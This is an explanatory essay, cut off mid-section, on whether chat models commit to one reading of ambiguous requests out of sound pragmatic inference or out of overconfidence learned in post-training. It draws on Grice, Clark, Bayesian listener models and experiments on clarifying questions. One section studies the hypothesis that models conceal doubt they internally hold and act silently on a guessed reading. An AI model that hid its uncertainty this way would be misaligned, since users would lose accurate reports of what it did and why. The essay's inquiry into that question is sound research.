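# Why chat models commit to one reading of an unclear request: pragmatic inference or learned overconfidence

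## What is at issue when a chat model picks one reading of an unclear request?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation. Many chat models can now also use tools to search a user's files, look up contacts and send messages. People write to chat models much as they write to each other, leaving out whatever seems obvious, so a request that is clear to its writer may have several meanings for anyone else.

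If a user tells an assistant "Send Alex the draft" and has two contacts called Alex, a colleague and a cousin, the request has at least two readings. A reading is a possible meaning that is specific enough to act on, in this case that the draft should go to the colleague or that it should go to the cousin. The user may also have several drafts, which would add more readings. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) notes that a definite description such as "the draft" presumes that the context makes clear which object is meant. The wording is the same when the context does not make this clear.

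Chat models often settle on one reading of an unclear request and answer it. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) call this implicit commitment and treat it as a fault that frustrates users and creates safety risks when the reading is wrong. One could also call it ordinary competence, since a human assistant who asked "which Alex?" every time the name came up would be tiresome and would usually get the answer everybody expected.

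### Four possible responses

An assistant that has found both contacts can commit silently, sending the draft to the colleague and reporting only that it was sent. It can commit and state the assumption ("I sent it to Alex at your office"). It can cover several readings, answering a question under each one or, for a message, perhaps preparing one to each Alex and letting the user choose. Or it can ask a clarifying question before answering, to find out which reading the user meant. Used alone, "commitment" means the silent kind, in which the assistant answers or acts on one reading without mentioning the others.

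*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) uses almost the same example. It recommends a question that names the candidates, such as Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success, over just "Which Alex do you mean?" According to the paper, asking matters most before risky actions, such as sending messages that outsiders will see.

Researchers who sort replies into classes like these have to decide how much to infer from what a reply leaves out. *AgentHabit* (2026) has a class for agents that proceed "with unflagged assumptions", which describes only the reply. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns agents that research a question and write a long answer, uses the classes Ask, Assume and Unaware, and puts every reply that shows no sign of recognising an ambiguity under "Unaware". But such a reply doesn't establish that the model was unaware.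 If a reply mentions only the colleague, the model may never have registered the cousin, may have given him some weight and had good grounds to dismiss him, or may have registered a real doubt and left it out. Most of the disagreement about commitment is over which of these is happening.

Nor does a high rate of commitment show by itself that something is wrong. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, rate a clarifying question as carrying no risk if wrong, and a silent rewriting of the user's query as carrying a high one. But a question costs the user time, and the rating leaves that out. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the cost into a formula for scoring a whole conversation:

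reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. The assistant should ask when a question raises expected accuracy by more than α. Suppose α is 10. If guessing finds the right Alex 95 times in 100 and asking finds him every time, a question gains only 5 points and the assistant should guess. If guessing succeeds only 60 times in 100, a question gains 40 points and the assistant should ask. The same calculation applies to covering several readings in one answer, with β charged for each extra word. That penalty can vary with the setting, so a long answer may suit a desktop screen but be useless to someone who is driving.

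The formula treats the answer as final, but real users can object to it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. Where mistakes are easy to correct, acting at once may be better even when there is considerable doubt about what the user meant. A wrong guess about whose timetable the user wanted to see is easy to correct, but sending a confidential draft to the cousin is not.

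### Unclear wording and two kinds of doubt

An expression is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and underspecified when it leaves out details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and says they will visit "one of my sisters". The meaning of the phrase is clear, but it doesn't specify which sister. "Send Alex the draft" is unclear in both ways. "Alex" could refer to either of two people, and "send" doesn't specify whether to use email or chat, or whether to add a covering note.

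Ambiguity and underspecification are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, treat ambiguity as a special case of underspecification, because every ambiguous sentence needs outside information to complete it. But a sentence such as "Don't spend too much" has only one reading and still leaves out what one should not spend. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test for agents, treats "ambiguous" and "missing" information as separate conditions and applies each to a task's goal, context and constraints. For an assistant, the most important question is whether the possible interpretations call for different actions. Saparina and Lapata similarly define a question as ambiguous if its distinct interpretations lead to different answers.

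Unclear wording doesn't always leave a listener in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat is cooked or raw, yet a customer would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at the butcher's. Similarly, if a user knows two people named Alex and has just spent an hour with the assistant revising a report for the one who is a colleague, hardly anyone would wonder which Alex the user meant. Linguists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge that two speakers both take themselves to share, and here it settles what the wording leaves open.

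When doubt does remain, it can concern what the user means or what the facts are. (A model's "doubt" is here a matter of probability, of weight spread over several options, and implies nothing about feelings.) Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call doubt about the meaning of a question denotational uncertainty and doubt about its answer epistemic uncertainty. For a question q, an answer a and possible meanings d, they join the two in one equation:

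P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) × P(d | q)

The probability a model gives an answer is the average of the answer's probability under each possible meaning of the request, weighted by how probable each meaning is. Suppose a user asks for Alex's phone number, and Alex could be a colleague or a cousin with a different number. If the model gives the colleague a 60% probability and is 90% sure of the colleague's number, that number's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The total is also 0.54 if the model is certain the user means the colleague but only 54% sure of the number. A clarifying question would help in the first case and checking the address book would help in the second, but the total alone does not show which is needed. Much research on confidence deals only with facts. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), for instance, distinguishes doubt about meaning from doubt about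 facts, then uses multiple-choice questions to keep the former out of the measurement. Evidence that a model is too sure of its facts therefore does not necessarily show that it is too sure of its reading of a request.

A model may also have no doubt about its answer because it doesn't know that another valid answer exists. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper calls the set of all valid answers the world answer support, and the part of it that a given model can produce the model-realizable answer support. A model that has information only about the 2016 film can produce only one of the two answers, so it will say "Scarlett Johansson" without concealing any doubt. Similarly, if an assistant's contact search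 returned only the colleague, its failure to mention the cousin is little evidence of either inference or overconfidence.

### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in detail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer the user. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the tokens in example exchanges where an assistant gives good answers. In preference training, people compare whole replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind more often, either directly from these comparisons or through a reward model trained to predict people's judgments. Many developers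 also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Preference training judges whole replies rather than single tokens, so if raters prefer a finished job to a question, it will push a model towards committing to one reading. This may or may not change the model's estimate of what the user meant. Lambert describes a view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and expects it to hold better for light post-training than for the computationally heavy recipes of the leading laboratories. It is therefore unclear how far post-training changes a model's estimates, and the two forms of the overconfidence account below differ on this.

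### The competing accounts

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the choice is right. In numbers:

- Over 100 requests, a model is 80% confident of its reading and is right 80 times: it is calibrated.
- Over 100 requests, a model is 95% confident of its reading and is right 80 times: it is overconfident by 15 points.

The model may state its confidence, or researchers may measure it, for example by giving the model the same request many times and counting how often it picks the same reading. A well-calibrated model can still commit to one reading. If it is 80% confident that the user means the colleague, it can still send the draft to the colleague every time without mentioning the ambiguity, and 20 drafts in 100 will go to the wrong Alex.

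The pragmatic account takes its name from pragmatics, the study of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning. It holds that a model commits to one reading because it competently infers what the speaker means. The model settles on the colleague because the wording, the context and the common ground make the colleague by far the most likely person. Wildenburg and colleagues note that people handle underspecified sentences almost without effort, and that leaving things out makes language efficient because drawing an inference takes less work than spelling everything out. If the account is right, a model's commitments should follow the evidence. If the hour of work on the colleague's report were removed, the model should commit less firmly and at some point ask, as people do under rules of their own.

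The overconfidence account claims that chat models commit to one reading more firmly than their evidence about the user's meaning warrants, and that post-training causes this. A base model that already put 95% probability on the colleague when 60% was right would be overconfident, but would give no reason to blame post-training.

The account comes in two forms. On the concealed-doubt form, the model still represents the doubt but post-training has taught it not to show it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) has this sort of gap in view when it contrasts making uncertainty visible with "silently committing to one assumed interpretation", and it recommends training that rewards clarifying questions and expressions of doubt instead of answer accuracy alone. On the erased-doubt form, post-training has removed the doubt from the model's own estimates, and there is nothing left to show. Some invented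 figures make the contrast plain:

| Account | How often users in this situation mean the colleague | The model's own estimate | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 95% | 95% | Draft goes to the colleague, no comment |
| Concealed doubt | 60% | 60% | Draft goes to the colleague, no comment |
| Erased doubt | 60% | 95% | Draft goes to the colleague, no comment |

The final column is the same throughout, so a transcript of one exchange cannot decide between the accounts. If the doubt is concealed, researchers should be able to find it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as ambiguity, from a model's internal activations. A changed instruction or a little further training might then be enough to get the model to ask a clarifying question. If post-training has erased the doubt, the model's estimate should stay near 95% however researchers measure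 it, and more encouragement to express doubt would not help much. To show concealed doubt, the probe would have to detect that the model gives the cousin a 40% chance, not just that two contacts are called Alex.

The pragmatic and overconfidence accounts answer partly different questions. The pragmatic account describes what the behaviour achieves, a good guess at the speaker's meaning, while the overconfidence account describes where the behaviour came from. Post-training might itself have taught a model to make better guesses. Both accounts may also hold for the same model on different requests. It may have good reason to commit after an hour's work on the colleague's report, and too little reason when "Send Alex the draft" opens a new conversation. Both can even be partly right about a single request, if the model correctly judges that Alex is more likely to be the colleague than the cousin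 but overestimates how much more likely. The accounts conflict only over whether a model commits to a particular reading more firmly than the evidence supports.

According to the design account, developers chose to have the model answer before asking for clarification by default, perhaps in a written policy, regardless of what it infers or how uncertain it is. One possible rationale, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues formalise, is that a user who can easily correct a wrong guess may lose less from it than from having to answer a question first.

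## When do people commit to one reading, and when do they ask?

The pragmatic account holds chat models to the standard of a competent human listener. Much of that standard comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who lectured at Harvard in 1967 on how people convey more than their words mean. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that a conversation would be irrational if it were a string of disconnected remarks. The people in it share a purpose, or at least a direction, and each expects the others to contribute whatever that purpose requires at the time. Grice named this expectation the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims of four kinds:

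- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and avoiding ambiguity.

Suppose a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can infer that it may well be open. Grice calls a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. To work one out, a listener relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both people have access to all of these.

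Grice's theory does not fit "Send Alex the draft" neatly, because the listener has to know which Alex the user means before the theory properly applies. Grice lists the identity of the people and things referred to among the data a listener uses to work out an implicature. His example is the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the circumstances can tell that some male person or animal either has a bad habit or is caught in a tool. To know what the speaker said, the listener must also find out who "he" is and which kind of vice is meant. Grice does not explain how listeners do this, and he discusses only deliberate ambiguity, which the speaker wants the listener to notice.

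The same kind of reasoning applies to the two Alexes. A user who meant the cousin could have foreseen the confusion and, following the maxim of Manner, written "my cousin Alex". The user wrote only "Alex", so the colleague is the better guess. But this inference holds only if the user noticed that the name was ambiguous.

Grice's theory does not favour answering over asking. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Grice says that the listener might well ask what this was supposed to imply, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. In a different context, the meaning might be so clear that nobody would need to ask. The maxim of Quality also applies to the listener's reply, so an answer based on a poorly supported reading falls short of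 Grice's own standard. Davies (2000) warns that readers tend to confuse Grice's technical term "cooperation" with the everyday notion. An assistant that gets on with the job may look more cooperative in the everyday sense than one that asks a question, but which of them is more cooperative in Grice's sense depends on what the exchange requires.

### Common ground and least collaborative effort

Grice mostly describes what a listener can infer alone. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how speakers and listeners work together to make sure they understand each other. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) say that a speaker refers to something by presenting a phrase, which the listener then has to accept. She can accept it by nodding, saying "right" or letting the conversation continue. If she can't tell which thing the speaker means,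 she can ask "Which one?", and they sort it out before going on.

Letting the conversation continue therefore signals that the listener believes she has understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that she may be mistaken or pretending. Someone who told a human assistant to send Alex the draft and heard "Done" would reasonably assume that the assistant knew which Alex they meant. If chat users assume the same of a model, they will be reassured when it silently commits to one reading, whether or not it had good grounds to do so. A reply such as "I sent it to Alex at your office" gives them a chance to notice a mistake.

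How sure people need to be that they have understood each other depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, propose that people try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People check more when the exact words matter. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. Two people can also apply different criteria to the same exchange, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old son understands a game long after the boy thinks he does.

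Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise their joint work, from the start of a remark until both accept it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker with little time may offer a rough description and let the listener improve it. In a recorded conversation, one speaker mentioned "that young gentleman from the park" and the other replied, in effect, "Joe Wright, you mean?" The exchange took only a few words, and the first speaker didn't have to come up with an unambiguous description.

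This complicates the inference from "Alex" to the colleague. On Grice's principles, a speaker who leaves something out presumably thinks the listener can supply it, but on Clark and Brennan's, the speaker may be making a first attempt and relying on the listener to speak up if it isn't enough. A listener who never asks would not be doing their part, and the speaker might not find out until something had gone wrong.

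The effort also depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can ask "Which one?" and get an answer within seconds. Clark and Brennan note that changing speakers takes more effort in typed exchanges, and that people then try to do more within a single turn. In media such as email, where the reader doesn't see a message as it is being written, having the other person correct a misunderstanding also takes a lot of effort. An assistant in a chat window therefore has a reason to guess, since a question takes up a turn, and a reason to ask, since correcting a bad guess takes one too.

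### The Bayesian listener

Neither Grice nor Clark gives a way to calculate how likely each reading is. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a model of the listener that does, based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Applied to the readings of a request, it is:

P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading) × P(reading | context)

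The last term is how likely the reading was before the listener heard the words. The term before it is how likely the speaker would be to choose those words if they intended that reading, and it represents Grice's reasoning about speakers. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies the two terms for each reading and scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the context makes it 75% likely that the user wants to write to the colleague and 25% likely that the user wants to write to the cousin. Suppose also that this user calls the colleague just "Alex" nine times in ten, but usually says "my cousin Alex" and uses the bare name for the cousin only three times in ten. These figures are invented, and they give:

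| Reading | Chance given the context | Chance of saying just "Alex" | Product | Chance given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| The cousin | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

The bare name raises the probability that the user means the colleague from 75% to 90%. Both people are called Alex, but the user would probably have worded the request differently if they had meant the other one. This kind of inference is the best case for the pragmatic account.

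The result depends on the figures being accurate. If this user calls both people just "Alex" nine times in ten, the name favours neither, and the probability that the user means the colleague stays at 75%. A listener who wrongly kept the figure of 0.3 for the cousin would be 90% confident but right only 75% of the time. The listener would have reasoned correctly, but a false belief about how the user talks would have made them overconfident by 15 points.

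### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask also depends on what a mistake would cost. A simple rule is to ask when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes half a minute of the user's time and always gets the right answer. The listener is 90% sure the user means the colleague, so committing has a 10% chance of error. If sending the draft to the wrong Alex wastes two minutes, because the user only has to send it again, the expected loss from committing is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes. That is less than the half-minute a question takes, so the listener should commit. If the draft is confidential and a mistake means an hour of apologies and explanations, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the listener should ask.

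Committing to one reading makes sense as long as the chance of error is no higher than the time it takes to ask divided by the time an error would waste. If asking takes 30 seconds, that limit is 25% for a two-minute mistake. For a sixty-minute mistake it is about 0.8%, so the listener has to be more than 99% sure.

Overconfidence therefore matters much more for some requests than for others. When a mistake wastes two minutes, a listener who is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time makes the same decision as a well-calibrated one. When a mistake wastes an hour, a listener who is 99.5% confident will commit, expecting to lose 0.3 minutes on average, but will lose an average of 6 minutes if they are right only 90% of the time.

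### How people behaved in *Act or Clarify?*

People might follow a rule like this without doing the arithmetic. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026). They predicted that people would ask more when they were less certain what the other person wanted, and that their uncertainty would matter most when the alternatives to asking had serious drawbacks.

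The first experiment had 125 participants, all native English speakers in the United States or Britain. Each read four short scenarios like this one: a customer walks into a bar that has two sorts of drink, such as cocktails and soft drinks, and asks "What drinks do you have?" The scenarios varied in whether customers were equally likely to want either sort or almost certain to want one of them. They also varied in whether there were two or four drinks of each sort, which made a complete answer short or long. Participants chose between a clarifying question, a full list, and two partial lists that each covered one sort of drink.

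The customer's question is clearly worded, but the customer's goal is unclear. Giving the full list is like covering several readings at once. Giving a partial list comes closest to committing to one reading, but the partial lists opened with an "if" clause that named the assumed goal, so nobody in this experiment could commit without stating the assumption.

When the full list was long, uncertainty raised the estimated odds of asking nearly fivefold (1.58 on the log-odds scale, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). When the list was short, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58). Instead, participants listed everything far more often when they did not know what the customer wanted. They gave partial answers more often when the list was long and the customer's taste was nearly certain. People committed to one goal when they had good evidence for it and a complete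 answer would have been tedious, much as the pragmatic account would predict.

#### The expected-regret model

Tsvilodub and colleagues built a mathematical model of these choices around expected regret, which is what one stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full knowledge of what the other person wants. In the model, a partial list is worth 1 if it matches the customer's goal and 0 if it doesn't. A full list always helps but costs something to recite, so it is worth 1 − δ, where δ is larger for longer lists. The expected regret of the best available reply r* is

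expected regret(r*) = Σ_g P(g) × [max_r U(g, r) − U(g, r*)]

Here g is a possible goal, P(g) is its probability and U(g, r) is the value of reply r if g is the goal. The expression in brackets is how much better the ideal reply for that goal would have been than r. In the example of the two Alexes, if choosing the right person has a value of 1 and choosing the wrong one has a value of 0, the expected regret of choosing the colleague is 0.1, which is the probability of error.

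The model then decides in two stages. First it asks a clarifying question with a probability that rises with regret:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

The parameter c sets the level of regret at which the probability of asking is one half, and τ sets how sharply that probability rises around that level. If the model does not ask, it chooses among the direct replies, favouring those with higher expected value.

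The team fitted the model to the first experiment. The average estimates were 0.32 for the cost of a long list and 0.11 for a short one, and a 49% or 17% chance that the customer wanted the less likely sort of drink. With the estimates of 3.60 for τ and 0.18 for c, the formulas give roughly these results:

| Situation | Best direct reply | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list, taste unknown | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
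| Long list, taste nearly known | List the likely sort | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short list, taste unknown | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short list, taste nearly known | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

When the list of drinks is short, the best reply is to name them all, whatever the customer wants. Learning the customer's taste would save only a little effort, so uncertainty about it has no effect on asking. When the list is long, uncertainty almost doubles the regret.

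The model closely matched how often participants asked, and did significantly better than three alternatives, including one without the penalty for listing and one without uncertainty about the goal. It fit the full set of replies poorly, partly because participants tended to favour whichever sort of drink the scenario mentioned last. The fitted curve also looks odd at its lower end, where it predicts about a one-in-three chance of asking even with no regret, though none of the four situations tests this.

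#### Awkward results in the second experiment

The second experiment used instructions, so it is closer to the case of an assistant given a task. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 120 participants and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they would be to open each cabinet, ask which one the pots were in, or respond in some other way. In other scenarios, the instruction didn't specify how to do something or by when. The seriousness of a possible mistake also varied, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

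Ratings for the clarifying question rose by about 20 points between no uncertainty and low uncertainty, but did not rise further between low and high uncertainty (estimated difference 0.03 points, interval −4.99 to 5.23). Ratings for acting directly fell at both steps, by about 26 points and then by another 8. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as support for the model's two stages, in which people first use a rough threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then weigh the possible actions more finely.

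The similar ratings for two and three cabinets are less surprising given that a guess would be wrong half the time with two identical cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. Both error rates are high enough that a question may be worth asking. But the scenario leaves out the case where the pragmatic account is most interesting, in which one reading is much more likely than another, such as when someone is 90% sure that the colleague is meant.

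The small effect of how serious a mistake would be is harder to explain. More serious mistakes raised the ratings for asking by 4.47 points out of 100, with an interval from 0.38 to 8.48, and lowered those for acting by 6.60. If people multiplied the chance of a mistake by its seriousness, uncertainty should have mattered much more when a sledgehammer was involved. The step from no uncertainty to low uncertainty added 18.60 points when mistakes were minor and 21.21 when they were serious, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost entirely.

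Perhaps asking a friend about a cabinet takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even to avoid a trivial mistake. People may also care less about imagined damage than real damage. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not vary the effort of asking and it collected ratings of likely behaviour instead of observing what people did. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not fit their model to these results, since they saw no obvious scale for comparing the harm of a tedious answer with that of a broken door. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that people consider both their doubt and the consequences of a mistake, but the evidence that they combine the two as the regret rule requires comes mainly from questions about things like drinks.

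### How often people ask in ordinary conversation

Outside the laboratory, people very often interrupt to sort out problems. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded informal conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled trouble with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

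Listeners signalled trouble mainly by making an open request such as "Huh?", asking about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or offering their own understanding for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). Across the languages, they tended to be as specific as they could, which takes more effort from the listener but saves the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the request and its answer together were about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble.

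A listener who asks "Joe Wright, you mean?" has already inferred the most likely reading and is asking the speaker to confirm it. People therefore do not always commit to a reading, even when they have a good guess about what the speaker means. An assistant could check its guess in the same way by asking "Alex from work?"

The figure of 1.4 minutes would be a poor target for chat models. It includes trouble with hearing as well as trouble with understanding. Noise, overlapping talk or another activity made "Huh?" much more likely, and background noise doesn't affect a model that reads typed text. Dingemanse and colleagues also counted only the occasions when somebody asked, not the unclear remarks that everyone let pass, so their data do not show what share of unclear remarks leads to a question. Finally, their speakers were together and could answer at once. A question is less useful when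 it may go unanswered, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a study of written exchanges on an internet forum, describes such repairs in its subtitle as "widely initiated but often uncompleted".

### People overestimate how well they understand each other

The Bayesian listener needs a realistic model of how speakers choose their words, and speakers are not very good at judging whether their words are clear. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", while trying to convey one meaning. The speakers expected their listeners to understand that meaning more often than the listeners did. Overhearers who also knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate in this way, which suggests that knowing the meaning is not enough to cause the mistake. According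 to the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers still believed that their intonation made the meaning clear even after a warning.

Familiarity can make this worse. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) describe a "closeness-communication bias", in which a friend may well understand the speaker more often than a stranger would, but less often than the speaker expects. After a user and an assistant have spent an hour on a colleague's report, the assistant has better evidence about which Alex the user means, but the user may also leave out more than the assistant can fill in.

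Keysar and Henly's speakers had to say the sentences they were given, so the experiment does not directly measure how often people choose ambiguous wording. But if people also overrate their clarity when they choose their own words, they will sometimes write just "Alex" when they mean the cousin, because the meaning seems obvious to them. Suppose this raises the chance of the bare name for the cousin from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability that "Alex" means the colleague then falls from 90% to 0.675 ÷ (0.675 + 0.15), or about 82%. A listener who overestimates how well speakers anticipate ambiguity will therefore be too confident that "Alex" means the colleague.

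Listeners also overestimate how well they understand. Lau and colleagues (2022) cite work by Kruger and colleagues in which people overrated their understanding of messages they received. These recipients did not know the intended meaning beforehand, so that knowledge cannot have misled them. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) tested listeners on languages they did not speak natively. Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. Listeners felt more confident when the language was close to their own, and this confidence helped to explain the larger overestimate. The experiment shows that people's sense of having understood can increase more than their actual understanding. However, an unfamiliar language differs from an unclear request in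 one's own, so the evidence bears only indirectly on the choice between two Alexes.

People may avoid the worst effects of this because misunderstandings in conversation are easy to repair. Two friends who misunderstand each other will often notice within a few remarks and can correct the mistake with little effort. Someone who delegates a task in writing may not see the mistake until the draft has reached the wrong person. A level of confidence that works well enough in conversation could therefore be much too high for written delegation.

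A chat model could therefore commit exactly as often as people do and still be poorly calibrated. It might have learned their habit of overestimating along with their skill at inference, or it might commit as often as a friend would while knowing much less about the user. Putting the same questions to models and people can show whether the two behave alike, and varying how serious a mistake would be can show whether either follows the regret rule. Neither test measures calibration, which requires knowing what the speaker meant.

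## Does post-training make models better at working out what a speaker means?

Most tests of pragmatic ability in language models check the model's reading against a meaning that researchers already know or agree the speaker intended. On many of these tests, models do better after post-training than before. This is the best evidence for the pragmatic account. If the training that supposedly makes models overconfident also makes them better at inferring intentions, some of their readiness to commit to one reading may be justified.

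Post-training can make a model better at working out what a speaker means and still make it overconfident, if its confidence rises more than its accuracy. Suppose a calibrated base model picks the Alex the speaker meant 70 times in 100, and the chat model built from it does so 85 times in 100. The chat model can then be 15 points more confident and still be calibrated. If its confidence has risen to 95%, it is overconfident by 10 points.

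### Early results on implicatures and ambiguous tasks

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of the exchange and "which means yes" to another, then counted a model as right if it gave the copy with the correct meaning the higher probability. For two chat models whose probabilities they could not see, they used the written answer. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

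The base models of the time scored between 51% and 61% when shown no worked examples. OpenAI's tuned models scored between 71% and 82%. The kind of tuning seemed to matter. Two models tuned with one instruction per dataset did no better than base models, while most of those tuned with a separate instruction for each example did much better.

OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so the cleanest comparison is between two 52-billion-parameter models from the company Cohere, a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned model 60.2%. With one example, the scores were 63.0% and 72.8%, and with five they were 65.1% and 75.4%. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the examples mainly showed the models what form of answer to give, and putting random labels on the examples did not lower performance. A low score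 can therefore partly reflect confusion about the test, a recurring problem in comparisons of base and chat models.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied a different kind of inference with a benchmark called AmbiBench. A model sees sentences labelled X or Y and has to label the next one. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so one labelled example doesn't show which of them the label depends on. More examples gradually make this clear. Over a series of twenty, the best OpenAI model trained on human feedback data outperformed the human participants but fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner. The same kind of training hurt a smaller OpenAI model, so the benefit depended on model size.

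In their most informative experiment, Tamkin and colleagues took the large model that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it on just 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six AmbiBench tasks. On the other two tasks, it then performed as well as the model trained on human feedback. A control version, fine-tuned on similar examples in which only one feature varied, did not improve. Training on ambiguous examples therefore helped with new tasks too, and the team suggest that OpenAI's human feedback data may have included similar examples by accident.

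The practice items contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences, usually enough to show which feature mattered, so the model learned to find the answer in the context but had little chance to learn what to do when it wasn't there.

### ALTPRAG and the stages of training

These early studies gave little evidence about which stage of post-training helped. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, compared models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training. Their sample of 22 consisted of all three versions of six models and four base models from the Qwen-3 family.

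The ALTPRAG dataset consists of short conversations, each with two possible replies. In one, someone asks a colleague leaving work on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is a plain yes with an explanation, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain what a reply is meant to convey and why someone might prefer it to the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the paper's authors checked the 1,298 resulting pairs and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each pair was used twice, once for each reply, for a total of 1,300 items.

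Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the explanations out of 10 for how well they matched the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, and models that had been through DPO generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages in pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won:

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
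|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

The later training stage did better in every comparison but one. The base version of OLMo-2-32B beat its SFT version by 56.7% to 43.2%, so supervised fine-tuning does not always help. Preference training, which critics most often blame for overconfidence, helped all six models. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work with a similar result, in which preference training on pragmatic data improved models' inferences more than supervised fine-tuning did.

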